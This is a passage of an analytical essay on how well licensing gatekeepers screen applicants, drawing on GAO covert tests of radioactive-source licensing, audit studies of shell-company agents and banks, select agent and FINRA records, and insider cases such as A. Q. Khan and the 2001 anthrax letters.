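In 2003 the GAO warned that terrorists could exploit weaknesses in the licensing of radioactive materials. It recommended that the NRC confirm, by inspection or otherwise, that buyers would use the material as they claimed. The NRC agreed, and in December 2006 it issued guidance listing 12 things an examiner should consider, such as whether an internet search turned up a real business. An examiner who saw no reason for suspicion could skip the suggested checks. A Senate subcommittee asked the GAO to find out whether the guidance was enough.

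GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2007) describes a test in which investigators used false names to register two companies, one in a state where the NRC issued licences and one in an Agreement State. Neither company had an office, equipment or customers. In February 2007 the investigators sent almost identical applications to the two regulators, asking to own machines that are common on construction sites and contain sealed radioactive sources.

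The NRC's examiner telephoned nine days later to ask for corrections. One was a promise to return the machines to the company's office before moving them to a new site. The investigators had no office, but they made the promise and received a genuine licence about four weeks after applying. The examiner had checked whether an honest company would keep the machines safe, but had not established that the company was real. The GAO thought that a visit, a web search or a few telephone calls would have raised serious doubts.

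The investigators then altered the licence to remove its limit on quantity and sent copies to two suppliers. Both offered to sell, and one proposed twice as many machines as the investigators had requested, with a discount. The combined order would have reached Category 3. The GAO didn't complete the purchases, partly because it had nowhere safe to store the material.

The state regulator also asked for corrections, but its examiner said she would inspect the office and storage area before granting a licence. The investigators withdrew the application. According to PBS (2007), officials in that state, Maryland, had told the investigators that the visit was part of a seven-month process. An honest company would therefore have waited about six months longer there than for the NRC's licence.

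When the GAO reported its results on 1 June, the NRC stopped issuing specific licences until it could decide what to correct. It published extra screening criteria 11 days later. NRC commissioner Edward McGaffigan said the agency was starting to require face-to-face meetings with applicants, but conceded that counterfeiting remained a serious problem. The NRC also stopped assuming that applicants were acting in good faith, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

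### Three empty offices

By the next test, regulators had instructions to visit every applicant they didn't know. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) reports that investigators created three fictitious companies and rented vacant premises for them, one in a state that the NRC regulated and two in Agreement States. In the first half of 2015, each company applied for a single well-logging source just below the Category 2 threshold. The investigators left the premises empty to see whether a visiting official would notice.

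Officials from the NRC and one of the states visited in May, found inadequate safety facilities and did not grant a licence. In the other state, an official accepted the company's assurances and handed over the licence at the end of the visit.

The investigators used the genuine licence to order one source, then used an altered copy to order a second from another seller. Both sellers were ready to deliver. Together the two sources would have made a Category 2 quantity, which would have required the company to run background checks on its staff and have much tighter security.

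White (2016), a health physicist at the NRC, replied on the day the GAO published its report. He stressed that the public was never at risk because the GAO had not obtained any radioactive material. That was true only because the investigators stopped before buying any. More informatively, he said the cause was that licensing staff in the third state had not completed all the steps in the procedure, whereas the officials who refused a licence had.

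The state revoked the licence and the sellers received a warning. By the end of 2015, all licensing and inspection staff at the NRC and in the Agreement States had completed retraining. The NRC also wrote to remind the states not to presume good faith. It had to repeat this instruction eight years after the first test, which suggests that officials find it hard to treat a plausible applicant as a possible fraud.

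The GAO made three recommendations. It considers one complete, because since 2019 the NRC's guidance has required an in-person visit to every unknown applicant, with questions about security. The other two, to track Category 3 sources centrally and to make sellers confirm Category 3 licences with the regulator, remained open in March 2026.

### Forged licences

For its third test, the GAO forged licences instead of applying for them. Starting in 2020, investigators set up five shell companies in four Agreement States and approached sellers with the forged licences. Two American vendors accepted a forged copy, took payment and shipped Category 3 quantities of radioactive material. The investigators inspected each package on arrival and refused delivery, so the material never left the control of the shipper or vendor. The GAO did not try to buy Category 1 or 2 quantities, for which a copy of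 the licence is not enough. But the two Category 3 purchases showed that a buyer might assemble a Category 2 quantity from several vendors.

The investigators also tried to buy from abroad, to test whether US customs officers would check the licence. One foreign vendor contacted the state that had supposedly issued the licence. The state recognised the forgery and told the FBI, which traced the order to the GAO. The vendor lost a sale by asking, which US rules did not require it to do.

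The GAO recommended that the NRC immediately require vendors to verify Category 3 licences with the regulator, and that it make licences harder to forge. NRC officials said they had the authority to order such checks at once but did not see sufficient grounds to do so. The GAO cited a 2019 accident at the University of Washington that cost $156 million in clean-up and other expenses, even though it involved less than a Category 3 quantity of radioactive material.

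The NRC reminded licensees to follow the existing verification rules. The reminder could achieve little, because those rules let a seller of Category 3 material rely on a copy of the buyer's licence.

The NRC had carried out neither recommendation by March 2026, according to the GAO. The commissioners did not decide on the Category 3 rule in 2024 because they tied two to two. They had split the same way in 2009 over whether to add Category 3 sources to the national tracking system.

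### Asking for an anonymous company

The GAO's tests each involved a handful of applications. For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman sent 7,466 enquiries to 3,773 company-formation agents in 182 countries. These agents register companies for clients, including many shell companies, which are legal entities with no staff or products. Most shell companies serve lawful purposes, such as holding property, but a criminal can hide behind one if nobody has recorded who owns it.

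The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, expects governments to ensure that investigators can find a company's real owner. In practice this usually depends on whether the agent who set up the company asked for proof of identity.

The researchers posed as 21 consultants who wanted a company, lower taxes and confidentiality. Their emails asked what the service would cost and which identity documents the agent would need. They assigned different versions of the email at random to measure how each change affected the replies.

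In the baseline version, the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. In the corruption version, he came from a country with a reputation for corruption and advised on government procurement. In the terrorism version, he was a citizen of a country that the researchers associated with terrorist financing and worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. Other versions mentioned the FATF's rules, threatened legal penalties or offered extra money for confidentiality. The researchers counted a reply as compliant only if the agent demanded a certified copy of an official photo ID. The table gives the main results as percentages of all enquiries, excluding the separate American sample.

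| Version of the email | No identity documents required | Some identification | Certified identification | Refused | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 9% | 16% | 19% | 11% | 45% |
| Corruption | 9% | 14% | 15% | 8% | 54% |
| Terrorism | 5% | 11% | 15% | 10% | 58% |
| Extra payment | 6% | 18% | 14% | 12% | 50% |
| Threat of penalties | 8% | 19% | 16% | 8% | 50% |

Across all versions and countries, 48 per cent of the replies did not ask for proper identification, and 22 per cent did not ask for any. Signs of corruption made almost no difference to how often agents offered an anonymous company. Signs of terrorism reduced such offers but did not lead more agents to ask for certified documents.

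Findley and colleagues conclude that agents demanded certified documents less often from customers who seemed corrupt. Most of the difference seems to come from agents who did not reply. Among those who did, 34 per cent asked for certified documents in the baseline version, 33 per cent in the corruption version and 37 per cent in the terrorism version. These figures are less reliable than those in the table, because agents who answered a suspicious email may differ from those who answered an ordinary one. But they still show no sign of the extra scrutiny that the FATF expects for risky customers.

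To test whether silence was a way of refusing, the researchers sent a harmless follow-up to agents who had never replied, asking only whether they were still in business. Over 90 per cent ignored that too, so most of the silence had nothing to do with risk. But the original emails were assigned at random, and the terrorism version went unanswered 13 percentage points more often, probably because of the customer it described.

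The researchers also calculated how many agents a customer would have to approach, on average, to get one offer of an anonymous company. It took 11.5 approaches with the baseline email, 11.3 with the corruption version and 18.5 with the terrorism version. Agents were more cautious towards a possible terrorist financier, who would therefore have had to email about seven more of them than the baseline customer.

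Threats reduced offers of anonymous companies only when they named a familiar enforcer. Mentioning FATF penalties had no significant effect, but in the United States, mentioning the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax authority, reduced such offers from 11 to 8 per cent of enquiries.

Only ten of the 1,722 firms in the American sample asked for certified identification. The United States did not license or regulate these agents, so this result reflects the lack of a rule more than a failure to follow one. Agents in tax havens did much better than those in rich countries, and none in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas offered an anonymous company. *Anonymous shell companies*, by Allred, Findley and colleagues, reports the same pattern in data from 1,639 firms.

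Findley and colleagues note that several countries that regulate formation agents had near-perfect records. This is some of the best evidence that regulating private gatekeepers can work. But the researchers could not assign regulation to countries at random, and places that depend on finance may have had other reasons to be careful. The first emails were sent in 2011 and 2012 (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022, *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*), so the results for particular countries may be out of date.

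### Asking for a bank account

For their next experiment, the same three academics registered 12 real shell companies and asked about 5,000 banks to open accounts for them. They also approached 7,000 intermediaries that set up companies and arrange accounts. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) describes the design. (The ICIJ is the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists.)

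The researchers varied the apparent risk by changing the wording of the emails and where each company was registered. Companies from Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh suggested corruption, a company and a trust from Pakistan suggested terrorist financing, and companies from the British Virgin Islands and the Seychelles suggested secrecy. Companies from Australia and New Zealand were the low-risk comparison. The researchers also varied the annual revenue the companies claimed, from $500,000 to $30 million, to see whether banks would overlook risk for a more profitable customer.

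Banks were less likely to reply, and more likely to refuse, when the company seemed linked to terrorist financing. Registration in a secretive tax haven had almost no effect on whether banks replied, but it made them less likely to follow the identification rules. About a third of the replies requesting further documents did not say that the documents had to identify the beneficial owner, so papers for any company representative might have been enough. The intermediaries paid even less attention to risk than the banks did.

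Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) conclude in the published summary of *Banking bad?* that banks distinguished only marginally, if at all, between high-risk and low-risk companies. The revenue a company claimed made just as little difference. These results fit poorly with the economic account of private gatekeepers, in which a bank weighs the profit from a customer against the risk of a fine. The researchers suggest that banks may instead follow fixed routines. If so, a larger fine might change little unless it led a bank to rewrite its staff's instructions.

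The experiment observed only how banks answered an enquiry, and no account was used. A bank could send every company the same form and check the risky ones more closely after they returned it. But some banks had not asked who owned the company, so they might have had no owner to check.

### Investigating the applicant and verifying the document

The NRC's examiner in 2007 and the state official in 2016 failed to investigate the applicant, and each issued a genuine licence to a company that did no business. The sellers who accepted altered or forged licences made a different mistake. They did not check the licences with the issuer.

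Each mistake needs its own remedy. If the first seller in 2016 had called the state, it would have learned that the licence was valid, because the error had happened earlier. A site visit could not have prevented the 2022 purchases, because the investigators never applied to a regulator that might have visited them.

Across the three GAO tests, officials visited or announced a visit four times, and only one of those cases ended in a licence. Five sellers relied on an altered or forged copy, and all five agreed to sell. The only seller known to have contacted the issuer uncovered the forgery. There were very few cases, but they suggest that checking with the issuer is quick and effective for sellers. A visit takes more time, and its value depends on whether the official is willing to doubt the applicant's claims.

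To verify a licence, a seller also needs a quick answer from its issuer. In 2022 only nine of the 39 Agreement States entered all their licences in the NRC's database, so a seller checking a Category 3 licence from one of the others would have had to contact the state. The GAO said that a restricted version of its report described another problem that could make the NRC's planned rule less effective.

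Most of the formation agents who broke the FATF standard made the more basic mistake of not asking for adequate documents. An agent could comply by keeping a certified copy of a passport on file, without checking it with the government that issued it. The experiment did not test whether agents would detect a forgery. Given how the sellers of radioactive material behaved, the agents' compliance rate probably overstates how well they could identify a determined criminal.

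### Weak points and crimes

A test is convincing only if the gatekeeper clearly should have refused. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered synthetic DNA that they thought suppliers should refuse to sell, and nearly all the suppliers filled the order. Industry representatives replied that the customer was legitimate, so a supplier could reasonably have approved the sale. That defence is harder to make for the GAO's tests, which used empty offices.

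Even a clear failure does not show how often the gatekeeper fails. One wrongful licence in three attempts gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for the failure rate of about 1 to 91 per cent. The GAO also chose where to apply and what to ask for. It warned that the results of a similar test, of 15 fictitious applications for subsidised health insurance, "while illustrative, cannot be generalized". The experiments on formation agents and banks are large enough to give meaningful rates, but only for unsolicited enquiries by email. A criminal might instead go through a lawyer or approach an agent whom other criminals recommend.

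How often criminals succeed also depends on how many of them try, so a failure rate alone does not show it. A licensing office that would approve one fictitious company in three licenses no criminals in a year when none apply. NRC officials told the GAO of 34 cases of theft, sabotage or vandalism involving high-risk radioactive material since 1990. That count may miss people who bought material with a forged licence, since a successful forger might never be noticed.

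The tests are relevant even though few crimes are known, because criminals can discover the same weaknesses that investigators did. When a crime is rare but very harmful, it makes sense to fix a weakness before anyone has used it, particularly if the remedy is as simple as a telephone call.

The GAO's tests also leave out honest applicants. The officials who refused a licence in 2016 were right to be suspicious of an empty building, but a genuine new company might wait for its licence before it buys equipment. The experiment on formation agents included low-risk customers, though they too asked for confidentiality. Agents refused 11 per cent of them outright, slightly more than the 10 per cent they refused in the terrorism version.

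## Programme records and studies of cost

Agencies' own records cover all real applicants, whereas covert tests use a few invented ones. Researchers have used such records to find out what licence holders do after they gain access and how the rules burden honest people.

### What the select agent programme counts

At the end of 2024, 230 organisations were registered with the Federal Select Agent Program and 8,902 people had approval for access to select agents, according to the programme's annual report. The programme granted 4,210 approvals that year, including renewals. It denied access to 18 people whom the FBI had identified as restricted persons, or about one for every 234 approvals. It had denied access to between 10 and 30 people in each of the previous nine years.

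Seven of the 18 were in the United States unlawfully, six had a serious conviction, three used illegal drugs, one was under indictment and one had a disqualifying mental health finding. None fell into the categories for terrorism or work for a foreign power. Four people appealed, and all lost. Some of the seven immigration cases may have been wrongful refusals of foreign researchers who applied before entering the country.

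Inspectors made 196 visits. The programme did not suspend or revoke any registrations. It put one laboratory on a corrective action plan and referred one for a possible fine over its inventory and records. It told the FBI about 14 security matters, including a trespasser and a suspicious email.

Nine of the 14 were losses, meaning that a laboratory could not account for some of its material. One laboratory found the missing material. The programme attributed the other eight losses to poor record-keeping, such as failing to note that someone had used up or destroyed a sample. No laboratory reported a theft, but some thefts may have gone unnoticed.

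Laboratories also reported 273 releases, a term that includes needle injuries and spills that might have infected a worker, as well as escapes from containment. Unregistered laboratories, such as hospital laboratories that test patients' samples, sent 190 of these reports, which accounted for 876 of the 945 people who received medical checks or treatment afterwards. Nobody fell ill. Registration can do little about exposures in unregistered laboratories, because staff often learn that a sample contains a select agent only after handling it.

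The programme also points out that since it began in 2003, no laboratory worker has died and no member of the public has fallen ill because of work with select agents in a registered laboratory. This is reassuring, but 22 years without such an event are compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a rate as high as one about every seven years. The record also does not show that the licensing rules prevented deaths or illnesses.

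The Federal Select Agent Program says it sent laboratories 164 final inspection reports in 2025, 88 per cent of them within its target of 30 business days. It had met the target for every report in the previous three years. Nineteen of the 20 late reports followed the lapse in government funding that autumn, which limited the programme's work for 43 days. Laboratories need to hear about their faults promptly, but these figures do not measure how well inspectors found them.

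### Lost and stolen radioactive sources

The IAEA keeps a database of radioactive material that has been lost, stolen or found where it should not be. Member countries reported 147 incidents for 2024, down from 168 for 2023. Only a few involved trafficking or an intention to do harm. In most, somebody mislaid a source, threw it out as scrap or stole the vehicle that was carrying it. More than half of the thefts reported since 1993 happened during transport, when the source is away from the locked store that the regulator inspected.

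Countries report voluntarily, so a fall from 168 to 147 could mean better security or less reporting. The figures also mix dangerous sources with weak ones. They are still better evidence than the count for pathogens, because a missing radioactive source is easier to notice than a missing pathogen and often sets off an alarm when it reaches a scrapyard.

### Why there are so few refusals

The programme could have reported 18 denials in 2024 whether the FBI's check worked well or badly. Suppose that 50 restricted people wanted access to select agents that year. If 32 of them knew they would fail the check and never applied, the FBI caught all 18 who did. If all 50 applied, the FBI caught 18 and missed 32.

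Employers also filter applicants before the FBI sees them. A university that checks criminal records when it hires will seldom put forward someone with a serious conviction. This would lower the refusal rate regardless of how well the federal check works. To tell these explanations apart, an investigator would have to test the check on people known to be ineligible, or re-examine a sample of those it approved.

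Counts of refusals also leave out applicants who withdraw. Since January 2020, firms that deal in cryptocurrencies in the United Kingdom have had to register with the FCA, which checks their defences against money laundering. By January 2023 the FCA had closed 265 applications. It had registered 41 firms, or 15 per cent, and rejected 29 applications as inadequate. The other 195 ended in refusal or withdrawal. A formal refusal damages a firm's reputation, so a firm that expects one has good reason to withdraw first. Counting only refusals would therefore make the FCA look much more lenient than it was.

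The cryptocurrency industry took the low approval rate as evidence that the regulator was obstructive. The FCA replied that many applicants had not understood how criminals might use their services or had sent in poor applications. Both could be true, and finding out how many of the failed applications came from honest, competent firms would require an independent review.

### Financial advisers who keep their licences

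Finance has unusually good records of what people do after they are licensed. In the United States, people who sell investments must pass examinations and register with FINRA, which publishes their employment and disciplinary histories in its BrokerCheck database. Egan, Matvos and Seru used this database in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019) to study about 1.2 million advisers registered between 2005 and 2015.

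BrokerCheck has 23 types of disclosure, some of them harmless. The researchers counted six as misconduct, including customer complaints that ended in a settlement, penalties from a regulator and departures from a firm after allegations. They left out pending complaints and those the adviser had won.

About 7 per cent of advisers had a record of misconduct. In the 2016 version of the paper, Egan and colleagues report that the median payment to a customer was $40,000 and that 38 per cent of currently registered advisers with a record had at least two cases. They calculate that this share would be under 7 per cent if misconduct were due to bad luck.

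An average adviser had a 0.6 per cent chance of new misconduct in a year. Among advisers who worked for the same firm in the same county in the same year, a past record of misconduct raised the chance by 2.4 percentage points. This made advisers with a record about five times as likely to offend as the average. The table shows what happened in the year after misconduct.

| | Advisers with misconduct | Other advisers |
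|---|---|---|
| Left their firm | 48% | 19% |
| Found another job in the industry, among those who left | 44% | 52% |
| Left the industry | 27% | 9% |

Firms often got rid of offenders, but other firms hired many of them. The new employers were usually smaller, paid about 10 per cent less and had more advisers with records of their own. Advisers who change jobs might be unusual, so the researchers also looked at firms that had closed, where everyone needed a new job, and found similar results.

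Some of the difference between advisers may come from how misconduct is recorded. A firm may settle a weak complaint to save legal costs, and an adviser with one complaint may attract closer supervision, which reveals more of his offences. Advisers with inexperienced customers may also have more opportunity to cheat. These explanations seem unlikely to account for all of the fivefold difference, since the comparison was between colleagues at the same firm.

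The study found that regulators seldom removed offenders, even though the evidence was in a public database. Nearly three-quarters of those with new misconduct were still in the industry a year later. The study cannot show whether licensing reduces misconduct, because everyone in it had a licence.

These advisers had roughly a 3 per cent chance of offending again in any one year. A rule that expelled everyone with a record would therefore expel about 32 people who would not have reoffended that year for each one who would have. Such a rule would be easier to justify for people with several offences, or in a field where one more offence could kill thousands.

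### From one regulator to another

Advisers who leave FINRA's register may stay in finance under another regulator. Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson (2024), in *Regulatory Leakage Among Financial Advisors*, combined FINRA's records with records of investment advisers and people licensed to sell insurance. Of the 456,906 people who gave up their FINRA registration between 2012 and 2022 and did not return, about 27 per cent were registered with another financial regulator.

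FINRA barred Terrence Pipenhagen in 2008 after alleging that he had sent clients false statements to hide their losses. In 2010 the federal commodities regulator fined him $150,000 and also barred him. In July 2022 he still held five types of insurance licence in Florida.

The study found that what advisers did after serious misconduct depended largely on their other licences. Misconduct raised the chance of leaving FINRA within a year by about 2 or 3 percentage points among brokers with no other registration, and by about 35 points among those who could also sell insurance.

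FINRA tried to push out brokers with a serious history of misconduct. In 2018 it proposed that firms should need its approval before hiring them, and in 2019 it proposed restrictions on firms that employed many of them. Honigsberg and colleagues compared the brokers covered by the proposals with similar brokers at the same firm in the same county who fell just outside the definition. The covered brokers became more likely to leave, but 98 per cent of those who left still held an insurance licence when the researchers checked.

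That figure mainly describes people who could already work in insurance, because almost all the extra departures were of brokers who already had an insurance licence. A person can also hold a licence without using it. But 92 per cent of former brokers in insurance were licensed to sell annuities, which are retirement products similar to the investments they used to sell, and fewer than 15 per cent were licensed to sell products such as home insurance. Former brokers with a history of misconduct also continued to offend more often than others in insurance.

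The research measured the displacement that economists would expect. FINRA could have correctly reported that thousands of high-risk brokers had left its register, even though many customers were still dealing with the same advisers under a less watchful regulator. When ThinkAdvisor asked about an earlier version of the research in 2021, FINRA declined to comment and the SEC did not respond.

### What the select agent laws cost research

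Scientists had warned that the laws of 2001 and 2002 would drive researchers, including those who work on vaccines, away from dangerous pathogens. Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* by counting publications on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus before and after the laws. For comparison, they used *Klebsiella*, a common cause of hospital infections that is not a select agent.

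The studies did not find that researchers left the field in large numbers. After 2002 more papers appeared each year and more new authors entered the field, but government funding grew much faster than the number of papers. The table gives the number of papers per million dollars of US research funding. The anthrax and Ebola figures come from Scientific American's *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research*, and those for *Klebsiella* come from Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*.

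| | Before the laws | After the laws | Increase in funding per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

The researchers described this as a two- to fivefold rise in the cost of select agent research, CMU Portugal reported, and also found restrictions on international collaboration. The comparison with *Klebsiella* suggests a smaller effect. Funding per paper rose by half even where the laws did not apply. If the same would have happened to the other two, the remaining increase is about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola. (Discover magazine reported that the *Klebsiella* figure had not changed, in which case no such correction would be needed.)

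Even after correction, the increase in cost per paper may be due more to the surge in funding than to the laws. After the anthrax letters, the government paid for new high-containment laboratories and for drug and vaccine development, which produce fewer papers per dollar than basic research. Scientists new to a field also take years to publish. *Klebsiella* research had no comparable surge in funding, so comparing against it cannot separate the effect of the laws from the effect of the rapid increase in spending. Anthrax research, the obvious place to spend money after an anthrax attack, had the larger increase in cost per paper, which fits this explanation.

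The 2010 executive order that led to Tier 1 (text reproduced by CustomsMobile) acknowledged concern that the cost and complexity of compliance could discourage research. One aim of the new tier was to concentrate the strictest security on the agents that most needed it.

More recent records show that the programme has shrunk. At the end of 2012 it had over 400 registered facilities and more than 13,000 people with access, according to Morse, a CDC scientist. By 2024 both figures had fallen by about a third or more, and the number of transfers approved each year had halved since 2015. Some laboratories may have left because of the paperwork. Others may have lost their funding or stopped needing the agents, which is the reason given by all three organisations that withdrew in 2024. The agencies have also taken some agents off the list, so a laboratory could leave the programme and continue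 the same research.

New laboratories can wait years for registration. Of the 15 applications the programme had to consider in 2024, it approved seven, applicants withdrew two, and six were still under review at the end of the year. Two of the 15 dated from 2019, and the programme approved one of these while the applicant withdrew the other. The programme does not publish the reasons for delays, but applicants may cause part of the wait themselves, for example if they have not finished their buildings.

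Safety rules do not always reduce output. The University of California tightened its safety rules after a research assistant's death in 2008. *Laboratory Safety and Research Productivity* (Galasso, Luo and Zhu, 2023) compares its laboratories that handle chemicals and biological materials with those that do only theory or computing, before and after the change, and finds no significant effect on publication rates. These laboratories did not have to wait for a federal agency to approve each person, which may be why the results differ.

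### Closed bank accounts

Wrongful refusals are easier to find in banking, because the people affected complain. In 2015 the World Bank surveyed firms that send migrants' earnings to their families abroad. Of the firms that replied, 28 per cent said they could no longer get banking services, as did 45 per cent of their agents. In a 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network, two-thirds of American charities that work abroad reported difficulties with banks. About 6 per cent had had an account closed. The most common problem was delayed transfers, which can matter as much as a closure if the money is for food in a famine.

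Both surveys relied on customers, who seldom know why a bank acted, and firms with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. The GAO therefore asked banks, and its 2018 report on the border with Mexico estimated that 80 per cent of banks there had limited or refused accounts for customers they considered a high risk for money laundering, because such accounts attracted closer oversight.

Counts of account closures cannot show how many were mistakes. British banks told the FCA that they had closed more than 340,000 accounts in 2021-22, up from about 45,000 five years earlier. Over the same period fraudsters made much more use of other people's accounts to move stolen money, so many of these closures may have been justified.

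Regulators have generally replied that they never asked banks to drop whole groups of customers. In July 2022 the American banking agencies said jointly that no type of customer presents a uniform risk and that banks should judge each customer individually. The Treasury concluded in 2023 that profit was the main reason for the closures. This finding only partly supports the regulators' defence, because the cost of checking a customer and the possible fine both reduce the profit on the account, and can make honest customers unprofitable even when the regulator leaves the choice to the bank.

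President Trump's order of 7 August 2025, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*, responded to a different complaint, that banks were dropping customers because of their politics, religion or lawful business. It told regulators to identify banks that had refused people on these grounds, which they could then fine, and to stop treating damage to a bank's reputation as a reason to intervene. In December 2025 the OCC reported that the nine largest national banks had restricted services to lawful industries such as firearms, coal and cryptocurrency.

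The order gives banks some reason to fear a wrongful refusal, where before they had none. It does less for a charity that sends money to Somalia, because a bank that closes the charity's account would usually cite the cost of money-laundering checks, and the order left the duty to carry out those checks in place.

### Waiting for a licence

In 2015 New York became the first American state with a special licence for virtual-currency businesses, known as the BitLicense. The application fee was $5,000, but the exchange Bitstamp put its total cost at about $100,000, including lawyers and staff time. Several companies, including Kraken, stopped serving New Yorkers instead of applying. By the end of 2017 the state had licensed four companies and given two others a trust charter, an alternative form of permission.

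New York's regulator responded in 2020 with a conditional licence, which lets a newcomer start by working with a company that already has full permission. It has also defended its caution by pointing to FTX, an exchange that never held a New York licence and collapsed in November 2022 owing its customers billions of dollars. This is a fair example of a refusal or delay protecting customers. But a slow review did not guarantee good companies. Coinbase, one of the first four licensees, agreed in January 2023 to pay a $50 million penalty for poor customer checks and to spend another $50 million improving them.

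Nobody knows how many of the companies that left New York were sound, because the application might have been too expensive both for companies with weak controls and for small, honest ones.

Nuclear reactors have the longest and most expensive reviews. NuScale, which designs small reactors, says it spent over $500 million and two million hours of work applying for approval of its first design. It applied at the end of 2016, the NRC's staff finished their safety review in August 2020, and the approval became final in January 2023. Executive Order 14300 blamed the NRC for the industry's decline, noting that only two of the reactors it had authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation.

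The history of those two reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, suggests that licensing was only part of the problem. Their owners applied in March 2008 and had a licence by February 2012. The reactors began commercial operation in July 2023 and April 2024, many years late and at more than twice the expected cost. NuScale's first customers cancelled their project in 2023, after the NRC had approved the design, because the expected price of its electricity had risen and too few utilities wanted to buy it. Licensing rules can also raise construction costs, for instance when a builder needs permission to change a detail, so the length of the review is not a full measure of their effect.

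The NRC has long said that the speed of its reviews depends on the quality of the application. In January 2022, after almost two years, it rejected an application from the company Oklo because Oklo had not supplied enough information about possible accidents. Its staff worked faster on a TerraPower reactor in Wyoming, finishing the safety review in December 2025, about 18 months after accepting the application. It will be hard to tell whether a faster review is as thorough, because serious reactor accidents are so rare.

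### Attacks that never happened

No agency publishes a count of the attacks its licences have prevented, and such a count would be hard to produce. Tracking the 18 people who were denied access to select agents in 2024 would reveal little, because so few people commit such attacks.

An agency can instead work out how much harm a rule would have to prevent to be worth its cost. The abandoned rule on Category 3 sources, for example, had an estimated net cost of $23.1 million. If a dirty bomb caused $1 billion of damage, at the low end of what the GAO feared, the rule would pay for itself by reducing the chance of one attack by 2.3 percentage points over the period covered by the estimate. If the damage were $10 billion, a reduction of 0.23 points would be enough.

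This does not show whether the rule would have achieved such a reduction. But someone who opposes the rule because of its cost has to argue either that an attack would do less damage or that requiring sellers to verify a licence would lower the chance of an attack by less than that.

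## Case reports of failure

Of seven well-documented failures in nuclear, biological and financial regulation, six began with a person or organisation that had valid permission.

### Insiders

In May 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined an Amsterdam laboratory that worked for Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German company. Urenco enriches uranium in centrifuges, which spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms separate from the lighter ones. Centrifuges can make fuel for power plants or material for bombs, so their designs were secret.

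The Dutch authorities gave Khan a limited security clearance that did not cover Urenco's enrichment plant at Almelo, but he soon visited the plant. In autumn 1974 his employer sent him there for 16 days to translate secret German documents about advanced centrifuges.

By then, India's test of a nuclear device in May 1974 had given Khan a motive, and he wrote to Pakistan's prime minister that year offering to help build one. A colleague, Frits Veerman, saw secret drawings at Khan's home and later said that his managers had ignored his warnings about Khan. The laboratory moved Khan to less sensitive work in 1975, after he asked suspicious questions at a trade fair. That December he left for Pakistan with centrifuge designs and the names of Urenco's suppliers.

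A Dutch government inquiry concluded in 1980 that Khan had probably helped Pakistan obtain essential knowledge of centrifuges. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he had not properly received the summons. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

A stricter background check in 1972 could hardly have detected an intention that Khan seems to have formed two years later. But his employer could have kept him within the limits of his clearance and investigated what Veerman had seen. The authorities may also have chosen to wait. Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister at the time, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Netherlands not to arrest Khan so that it could watch him. If so, the CIA faced the same choice as a bank that keeps a suspicious account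 open for the police, but losing track of him had much more serious consequences.

Pakistan bought many of its centrifuge parts openly from European companies because export rules did not cover them. Exporting countries agreed on common controls for such dual-use equipment only in 1992, after inspectors uncovered Iraq's weapons programme. In April 2004, two months after Khan confessed on television, the UN Security Council required every country to adopt laws against helping private groups obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

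The anthrax letters of 2001 may also have been an insider's work, though no court has confirmed who sent them. The letters, posted to news organisations and two US senators, killed five people and made 17 others ill. In February 2010 the Justice Department closed the investigation, concluding that Bruce Ivins had acted alone. Ivins had worked for two decades at the army's biological laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, where he looked after a flask of anthrax spores that investigators identified as the source. The Black Vault, a document archive, records that he took his own life in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him.

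The FBI had asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review its laboratory work. According to the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011), the reviewers agreed that the FBI had correctly identified the strain, but found that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. The committee's vice chair told KUNC (2011) that the evidence supported a link to Ivins's flask but did not prove it, and the committee could not rule out other sources. It did not judge the rest of the case, which included records of the nights Ivins had spent in the laboratory. The FBI replied that it had never relied on the science alone.

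Investigators had earlier spent years pursuing the wrong man, Steven Hatfill, another scientist who had worked at Fort Detrick. The government paid him a settlement worth about $5.8 million in 2008, and the Justice Department's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) has a section on how the FBI eliminated him as a suspect.

If the FBI was right about Ivins, a better check on him might have prevented the attack. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts, with court permission to read his medical records, reported in 2011 that his psychiatric history should have disqualified him from a security clearance. It thought the army could have discovered this by following up on what he disclosed. But the panel read the records knowing what the FBI accused him of, and many people with similar histories never hurt anyone. Excluding everyone who has had treatment also gives staff a reason to avoid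 it.

Ivins kept his access to anthrax until late 2007, so the FBI records check that Congress added in 2002 evidently did not exclude him. The suitability assessments later introduced for Tier 1 agents are closer to what the panel thought was missing. When Fort Detrick stopped most of its work in 2009 to count its samples, it found more than 9,000 that its database did not list. Better inventories would have helped less than suitability assessments, though, because even a perfect list would not have revealed the theft of a trace amount.

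### Licensed institutions

Dugway Proving Ground, an army site in Utah, caused a danger by accident, without an employee betraying it as Khan had betrayed his employer. Dugway grew anthrax for research on detectors and protective equipment, killed some of the spores with radiation, and sent them to other laboratories. The select agent rules did not cover dead spores, so the recipients did not have to register and Dugway could use a commercial courier.

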